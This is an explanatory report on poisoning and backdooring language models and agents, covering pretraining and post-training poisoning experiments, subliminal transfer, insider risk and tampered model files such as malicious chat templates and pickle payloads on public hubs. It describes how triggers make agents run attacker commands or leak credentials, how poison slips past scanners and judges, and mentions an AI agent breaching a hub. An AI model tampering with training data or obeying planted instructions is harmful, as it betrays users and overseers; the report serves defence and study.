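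They tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a support ticket. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in the victim's own request. The poisoned documents were varied technical writing. Those that looked like ordinary prose worked much better than those that imitated chat transcripts, so a filter that looks for transcripts would miss the stronger attack.

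Against the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. The team gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. The share of all answers that contained the command was lower, at 50.9% with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one.

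Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt figure is the right one because an agent in real use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable when the trigger is a path that appears in a company's everyday work. For the rare trigger, the attacker would first have to expose the agent to the string repeatedly.

The two sets of figures also show that some prompts are much more vulnerable than others. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³²). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts.

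Some of the gap between the two triggers may come from the tasks in the test prompts. The prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is plausible. For the rare trigger, the team deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. Models trained without the poison never wrote the attacker's command on any of these prompts, so the poison caused the behaviour for both triggers.

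Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare trigger, it rose from 2.1% to 4.0% and 10.5%. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean text and poison, so dilution can't explain the trend. The 51.9% figure is very rough, because the rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three random seeds.

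Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents were about as good at command-line tasks as the clean agent, and they never wrote the attacker's command on a standard set of those tasks. When given copies of the attack prompts without the trigger, they wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers.

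Testing a model before post-training could also mislead a developer. At that stage, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 1.3% in one 4-billion-parameter run and 85.0% in another. The rate averaged 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model had by then learned the format agents use to give commands. Later training stages barely changed the rate.

### Why the results don't form one curve

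Plotting all these experiments on one graph of attack success against the amount of poison doesn't work, and the arithmetic shows why.

| Planted behaviour and model | Corpus in tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Perplexity rises by more than 200 |
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Perplexity rises by more than 200 |
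| Command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |
| Command, rare trigger, 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts |
| Command, rare trigger, 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% of prompts |

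The last column mixes two scales. The rise in perplexity measures how garbled the text becomes, while the percentages give the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. The gibberish results also come from models that had no post-training, while the command results come from finished agents. The 92.7% attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250-document attack, so the two results together don't show that 250 documents could take over an agent 92.7% of the time.

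Hu and colleagues tested 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers. The attacker's command never appeared after post-training. This shows that a few hundred documents aren't always enough, but it isn't a clean test of Souly's number because the documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, they totaled about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of Souly's amount.

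With 2,500 documents, the total was 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's 420,000. The rare trigger then worked on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), or about 22 of 32,000 answers (0.07%) when each answer was counted separately. The backdoor behavior never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was present but very weak. With twenty times as much poison, the trigger worked on only 0.8% of prompts. Each run used a single seed, and the team attributes the unexpected order of the results to noise.

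The same problem affects what might otherwise be the best evidence against a fixed count. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The larger corpus may have diluted the poison, but chance probably played a large part, because the smaller model's result with 50,000 documents was also higher than its average with 500,000 in the main experiment. The agent experiments don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the corpus matters.

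The comparison suggests that developers who want to limit each source should limit tokens as well as documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one page into the corpus could make that page longer. A cap of 100 documents per website would do little if each document could be as long as a book.

### When clean data helps and when it doesn't

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger test of whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters, this time for fine-tuning. It trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to send out its user's credentials once the date passed a certain year. Across 161 runs, it varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

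The poisoning never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned examples predicted success, not their percentage, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in Souly's fine-tuning tests. The threshold was about ten times higher than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. A more complicated behaviour may well need more examples, though the models and training methods also differed.

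Near the threshold, the attack's success depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data mixture had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training loss, the usual measure of how well training is going, was almost identical, so a developer watching it would not have noticed anything wrong.

Clean data did help the attacker in one important way, by teaching the model not to misbehave when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest would have been much easier to notice.

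Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without this fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the grading-script instruction rose to 16%.

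The proposed explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so that data alone doesn't teach the model to link the bad behaviour to the trigger rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show the difference. The effect appeared in small models, on datasets built to show it, and random web text is unlikely to contrast so neatly with an attacker's pages. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that adding clean data is always harmless.

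Percentages remain useful for an attacker who only wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the corpus, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 2, halving the poisoned share would cut Δ to a quarter. The fitted values weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

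In this case, adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison does help, because it lowers ε. This plausibly differs from backdoors because training on clean text teaches the model to predict it, which directly counteracts general damage. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean text may never contain, so training on billions of clean tokens may not weaken it.

### From experiments to real training runs

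The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the largest tested as an agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that Souly's result, which showed that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, doesn't prove that 250 can teach a frontier model a complicated way of stealing data.

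Real models are also trained on far more text for their size. OLMo's full corpus was about 20 times larger than the part Zhang and colleagues used, and provides nearly 300 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only for their two smaller model sizes. Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage of selected, high-quality data. Nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive that stage, though the slow decay in the Pythia runs suggests it might weaken somewhat.

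If the fixed count did hold for the 11-trillion-token corpus, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 26 million. A filter would have to pick nearly all of them out of a huge amount of harmless text.

All three teams put the poison straight into the training data, after any filtering. An outside attacker must first get it through the crawl and the filters. For comments posted automatically on web pages, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of attempts would reach the final corpus. At that rate, 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automation. The 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would take about 385 million. An attacker with their own websites might have a higher success rate. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

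Souly's 250-document result also calls for caution because the behaviour it tested was gibberish, which is harmless, easy to learn, and not something clean post-training specifically targets. Safety training works directly against harmful compliance, which was the only attack in Zhang's experiment that failed to persist, even with 100 million tokens of poison. The agent's malicious command did persist, perhaps because nothing in its post-training discouraged it.

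Companies that train frontier models could test this at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check at the end which ones still work. A company would have to accept a few deliberate oddities in its product, but it would learn how much poisoned text it takes to backdoor a model trained with its own pipeline.

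## Checking fine-tuning data and human feedback

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the company orders or selects most of it, so a few people could read much of it. But each example has more influence on how the assistant behaves, and the people who supply the examples know what they are for.

### Who can change each stage

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Contractors write some of these, data vendors sell others, and another model may generate the rest. Examples from any of these sources can plant a backdoor directly, by pairing a trigger in the question with the attacker's chosen behaviour in the answer.

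Preference comparisons come next. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model's predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

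Training pushes the reward model to score the answers annotators chose above the ones they rejected. An annotator who picks the worse answer whenever a trigger appears therefore teaches the model to score bad answers highly when that trigger is present. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the annotators' comparisons.

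For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass tests, a program can assign the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators can't poison this kind of training because it uses no human labels. But whoever writes the tests or can edit the grading program still controls the reward.

Users have the least access, but their votes can affect a model if the company trains on them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who can't write the model's answers but can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a false one, and then upvote it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them malicious. To find the upper limit, they first put false answers straight into the data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions,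 while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. The attack also worked with only prompts and votes, and could plant invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. A popular product collects far more than 2,000 votes, so one user would supply much less than 10% of them. But that may offer little protection, because Souly and colleagues found that the percentage of malicious data mostly doesn't matter in fine-tuning.

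Finally, the company's own engineers combine all this material into the training files. They can change any part of it, possibly after everyone else has finished checking.

### Early experiments on feedback and model size

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and, in some of them, added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) lowered a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. On prompts without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74% even when they poisoned 10% of the data.

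Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the assistant was much harder. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, though 3% was enough if PPO ran for twice as long or the attack targeted a single topic. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

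Later work found that backdooring a model trained with DPO can take less poisoned data, partly because DPO has no separate reward model for the backdoor to get through. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024) asked whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more from poisoned examples of harmful compliance and political bias. The trend was similar for a backdoor that made models write vulnerable code in a certain year, but not statistically significant. One model family, Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite trend.

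Bowen and colleagues used 5,000 examples in every set, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage. Souly and colleagues did that a year later. Bowen and colleagues also found a weakness in automated screening when OpenAI's moderation system blocked a fine-tuning set made up entirely of reworded harmful examples but accepted one in which they were 2% of the data. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the accepted set refused only 4% of harmful test requests.

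### Poisoning more than one stage

These experiments mostly looked at one stage at a time. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning example answers and preference comparisons, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Their fine-tuning set consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 examples of the model refusing a harmful request. To poison an example, they added an ordinary-sounding phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer.

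Poisoning 90 examples, which made up 2% of the refusals and 0.37% of the whole set, was enough for an attack success rate of over 90%. Without the trigger, the model almost never complied.

However, the 90% figure was measured before preference training. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the success rate almost to zero. A company that also does preference training, using comparisons it can trust, would largely neutralise this attack without knowing about it.

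The attack worked again when the comparisons were also poisoned. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO. The counts are based on the assumption that the team used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, which Rando and Tramèr had also used.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Total poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
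| none | 1.5% (about 640) | about 640 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | about 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | about 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues measure how much data the attacker poisons by adding the two percentages together. They conclude that splitting 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all on comparisons. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the split attack also used about 190 fewer poisoned examples. This makes the result more worrying, because about 23 bad example answers could replace a couple of hundred bad comparisons.

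With PPO, neither kind of poison did much by itself. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect unless the example answers were poisoned too, and even the combination failed on the smallest model. Rando and Tramèr succeeded with 5%, possibly because their main experiments also included the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. But they said the attack works without that step, so the two papers still disagree on this point.

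Sanderson and colleagues say clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor, but their experiments give limited support for this. In the two-stage attacks, the comparisons were poisoned from the start, so these attacks didn't test whether a backdoor could be revived after cleaning. The closest test ran clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor mostly failed to return. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO, so the last stages need at least as much checking as the first. The success rates also count any agreement to help, even without details, so they measure willingness more than actual harm.

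### Data written by another model

Companies often have one model, the teacher, write training data for another, the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

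Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and reported almost none between different base models. Their mathematical explanation is that training a student to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's if both started with the same weights. Developers could therefore avoid the problem fairly easily by using a teacher from another model family.

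*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker than when teacher and student shared a model. When both were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did so, typically by less than one point. But sharing a model gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common way to train small models.

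Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights rather than a small adapter, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed after training. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while adjusting all the weights, but only in a very small model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may have acquired only the concept of owls, not a liking for them. The same paper cites work in which backdoors transferred this way, which would matter more to a company than a preference for owls.

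Companies are unlikely to train on lists of numbers, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to ordinary instructions in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, but student models from several other model families still came to favour the target.

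None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. A model acting as judge was told exactly what the attack was and whom it favoured, but it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean examples about as often. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the failure wasn't caused by a poor judge. Having another model reword every answer weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

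Still, most of these datasets were entirely poisoned. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in clean data from other suppliers should therefore help, unlike in Souly's experiments. The attack suits someone who controls a whole delivery of data, or the instructions given to the teacher model that writes it, but is a poor choice for a single contractor.

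A model can also influence another model by grading it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait gave the rewards, and some student models acquired the trait from the scores alone. The paper established transfer in only some of the 48 combinations it tested. A set-up that worked for one pair of traits could fail for another, and the paper explains these differences by tracing each stage between the judge's scores and the student's behaviour.

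### Is private data safer?

The usual argument for worrying less about post-training data is that it is private. An attacker can poison a web crawl just by publishing a page, but to poison example answers they usually have to work for the company or a supplier, or break into one. Researchers tend to assume this access rather than demonstrate it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, is unusually explicit about this, calling access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

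Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, accept that most post-training data is private but think companies may underestimate insiders. An insider can read the data filters and write poisoned examples to get past them, whereas someone who poisons public pages has to guess what the filters catch. Banerjee and Aarne also think post-training data probably gets less vetting because companies expect attacks on public data. They list executives, who can often override security controls, among the possible insiders. They treat misaligned AI agents as a separate threat, because a model that helps train its successor could tamper with the training.

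Some evidence supports this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a press report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. The case shows that insiders act on such access, but because it involved code, it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned post-training data. Intruders have also breached Mercor, a vendor of training data.

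Keeping data private excludes anonymous strangers, who are probably the most common attackers. Annotators, vendors' staff and users whose votes the company reuses can still poison it, and there may be thousands of them. We can therefore expect fewer attempts on private data, but each one is more likely to work.

Poisoning takes few examples in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Souly used 250 documents to teach a model to produce gibberish, and Sanderson used 90 examples to teach one to comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach that compliance with 100 million tokens of pretraining poison, but it didn't last. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, particularly as the behaviour Sanderson taught didn't last through clean preference training either.

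Post-training data is much easier to inspect than pretraining data. At one minute per example, one person could read all 24,500 examples in about ten working weeks, which is expensive but possible. Poisoning is also easier to undo. If the company finds poison in its example answers, it can go back to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages. If the poison is in the pretraining data, the company may have to start again from the beginning.

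### What to check before training

The company can start by asking its vendors who writes and ranks the examples, whether they use subcontractors or other models, and who can edit a batch after it is finished. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* also suggests asking whether cryptographic signatures would reveal tampering. If a model generated the data, the company needs to know which model it was and what instructions it was given, because the poison in Phantom Transfer came from an instruction that never appeared in the dataset.

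No one at the company should be able to change a training set alone. A second person reviews each change and approves a hash of the file, and the training job rejects any file with a different hash. This rule has to bind executives too, and it has to cover reward code, grading instructions and the data for safety filters. A LessWrong post, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier. Two-person approval slows the work, and it fails if the two people collude or the reviewer approves changes without reading them. If an engineer's AI agent proposes a change, the engineer shouldn't count as the second person.

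A tamper-evident log records who changed what. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone rewrites an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. The company should keep copies of the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't reach, because otherwise they could rewrite an entry and recompute every later hash without being detected. If someone is found to have poisoned the data, the log helps investigators find everything else that person changed, though it doesn't prevent poisoning.

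Duplicate annotation makes it harder for one annotator to control a label. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the annotators, and the company sends each comparison to three annotators at random and takes the majority label. The attacker controls the result only when at least two of the three are theirs, which happens in about 0.7% of comparisons (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). That is far below the 5% poisoning rate needed against PPO, but still above the 0.5% reported for DPO. Rando and Tramèr also note that the process would be more robust if different people wrote the prompts and ranked the answers. In their set-up, the same person did both.

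It also triples the cost, and disagreement is weak evidence of malice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A company that dismissed everyone who often disagreed would lose many honest people and could change what its model learns to consider harmful.

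Sampling means having people read a random part of the finished dataset. Suppose reviewers read 500 of Sanderson's 24,500 examples, 90 of which are poisoned. The chance that the first one they pick is clean is 24,410 out of 24,500, and so on for each later pick:

chance of finding none = (24,410 / 24,500) × (24,409 / 24,499) × … × (23,911 / 24,001) ≈ 0.16

A random sample of 500 examples has about an 84% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and would include 1.8 on average. Reading 800 would raise the chance to about 95%. It would be much better to draw all 500 from the 4,500 refusals, where an attacker who wants harmful compliance is likely to put the poison. That sample would include about ten poisoned examples on average, and would almost certainly include at least one.

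A reviewer may pick out a poisoned example to check and still not recognise it. Sanderson's poisoned example answers are easy to spot because the model openly helps with a serious crime. Poisoned comparisons are much harder to spot, because harmful prompts belong in this kind of dataset and a swapped label looks like an honest mistake or a difference of taste. In one of Sanderson's comparisons, both answers to a threatening question were harmless and vague, so either choice would have seemed reasonable.

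The clearest clue may be a phrase that recurs next to odd labels, but reviewers can only notice this if they see it at least twice. With 90 poisoned examples in the dataset, a sample of 500 has about a 55% chance of including two or more. If reviewers recognise each poisoned example only half the time, their chance of catching any falls from 84% to about 60%. At a recognition rate of 5.8%, the best for the judge in *Phantom Transfer*, that chance would be about 10%, and false alarms would make even those detections hard to use. A computer search for repeated phrases across the whole dataset would be a useful addition because it doesn't depend on which examples are sampled.

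Held-out comparison tests how the data affects a model instead of inspecting the data itself. The company trains one small model with a new batch and another without it, then compares their answers to questions the supplier has never seen. This can reveal a bias that affects every user, such as a preference for one company's software. It is much worse at finding backdoors. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models looked normal on held-out data until someone added the trigger, and a company testing a supplier's batch wouldn't know the trigger.

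## Accepting model files from outside

A company that downloads a pretrained model can only check the files and decide how far to trust the publisher. Opening some of these files can run an attacker's program, so the company needs to do some of the checks before loading anything.

### What is in the download

A model on a public hub such as Hugging Face is usually a folder. The weights take up most of the space. The folder also holds a tokenizer, a chat template and a configuration file that describes the network's shape, such as the number of layers. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single piece of text the model reads, marking which parts came from the user. Some folders include an adapter, or Python code for networks too unusual to describe in a configuration file.

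People who run models on their own computers often download a GGUF file, which packs the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template together. The weights are usually quantised, meaning each number is stored less precisely to make the model smaller.

| Part | Can it run code on the machine? | Can it change the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter in pickle format | Yes, on loading | Yes |
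| Weights or adapter in safetensors format | No, unless the loader has a bug | Yes |
| Configuration | Not directly, but it can point the loader to Python code | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Only if it comes with its own code | Yes |
| Chat template | Only if the software runs it without restrictions | Yes, on every request |
| Python code | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes |

The widely used Transformers library runs a model's own Python code only if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. The code can then do anything the user can. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). A company that refuses such code therefore gives up few models, though some well-known ones, including DeepSeek R1, have included it.

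Templates could run code in llama-cpp-python until its developers fixed the flaw in 2024. When the template engine is properly restricted, a template can still add hidden text to the conversation, and attackers now do this.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and many PyTorch models use it. It can save almost any kind of object, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as data. A small interpreter inside Python follows them in order:

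1. An instruction names a function, and the interpreter imports it. In an honest model, this might be the function that rebuilds a tensor, a block of numbers.
2. Other instructions supply the values to pass to the function.
3. A further instruction calls the function with those values and keeps the result.

The format doesn't limit which function the file can name. If an attacker names one that runs operating system commands, the attacker's command runs during step 3 with all the user's permissions, before anyone has used the model.

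PyTorch now guards against this by default, with a "weights-only" mode that allows only a fixed list of functions. But some legitimate models need functions that aren't on the list. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a test in which this mode flagged 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models, about one in seven. The developers of some popular libraries tell users to switch the mode off.

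A safetensors file starts with a list of its tensors, giving each one's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the tensors' numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory. The format has no way to give the loader instructions or name a function, so an attacker can't make the loader call one. The loader also rejects a file with bytes left over after the last tensor, whereas GGUF loaders ignore the extra bytes.

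None of this helps against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Souly's gibberish models would load from safetensors without any warning. The loader can check that the right number of weights are present, but not what the network will do with them. If the model is an agent with command-line access, a backdoor can cause malicious code to run on the machine despite the safe format.

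### Confirmed attacks on public hubs

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the largest recent search for tampered models. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

One account, Mir2k, had added a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker remote control) to the end of two model files, where it did nothing because loaders never read that part. On the day of the scan, the account changed both models' templates so that every reply would start with a command that unpacks and runs the trojan. The other account, timdedid, published three models whose templates tell coding agents to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the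 Model* (2026), an extremely common phrase in the user's message triggered this.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too high, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a Mir2k user also had to run the command. Düzgün counted 1,946 downloads of the Mir2k models a day after the templates changed, so most of those copies probably held the trojan without the instruction that starts it. Removing the models from Hugging Face didn't remove every copy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Ollama, another distributor, still offered a file with the same hash as one from those repositories.

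Düzgün's tool inspects GGUF files, so its count of five in 3.27 million doesn't rule out other methods of attack. The same week, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose Python code was designed to steal credentials from anyone who loaded it with remote code allowed. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent built the model and then ran its code on the agent's own machine, exposing the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

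Other attackers publish malicious files under a famous name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no neural network. Claw Times describes a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, thought that most of the likes came from automated accounts and that the download count might also be false. Developers often treat download and like counts as a sign that a model is safe.

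For pickle files, Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier searches. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (0.012%), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (0.11%). The searches used different tools and samples, so neither gives a dependable rate for the whole hub.

An attacker could also break into the hub. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models.

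### Names that change hands

A model's address on a hub normally consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can upload a different model at the old address. Anyone who runs a script or follows a tutorial that still uses that address will then download the new model. Expired domains create the same weakness in the image datasets Carlini studied, but here the victim gets a whole model instead of a few images.

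Attackers who steal a publisher's password or token don't need to wait for a name to become free. Siddiq and colleagues' threat scenarios include a hijacked account, a malicious copy of a legitimate model, and tampering with cached files. The study describes these as things that could happen and doesn't count how often any of them has.

### What experiments show about templates and scanners

Researchers had demonstrated template attacks before Düzgün found them in real use. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed the templates of 18 models from seven families without changing the weights. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and hardly changed otherwise. The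 attack worked about equally well in all four programs the team used to run the models.

The team also tested changed templates on agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and still completed the purchase normally. Defences against prompt injection mostly didn't help, because they check messages and web pages for instructions, while the template puts its instruction where the operator's instructions normally go.

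Hugging Face's scanners did not flag a poisoned model that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The scanners look for malware and unsafe pickle files, and a template is just text. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by publication. Reviewing templates may be manageable, because the 1.8 million GGUF files the researchers counted on Hugging Face in April 2026 had only 3,130 different templates among them.

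Scanners can also miss malicious pickle files. Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 for each of three new attacks. They ran five open-source tools on these models and on 3,000 popular, apparently harmless ones.

| Tool | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
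| PyTorch weights-only mode | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

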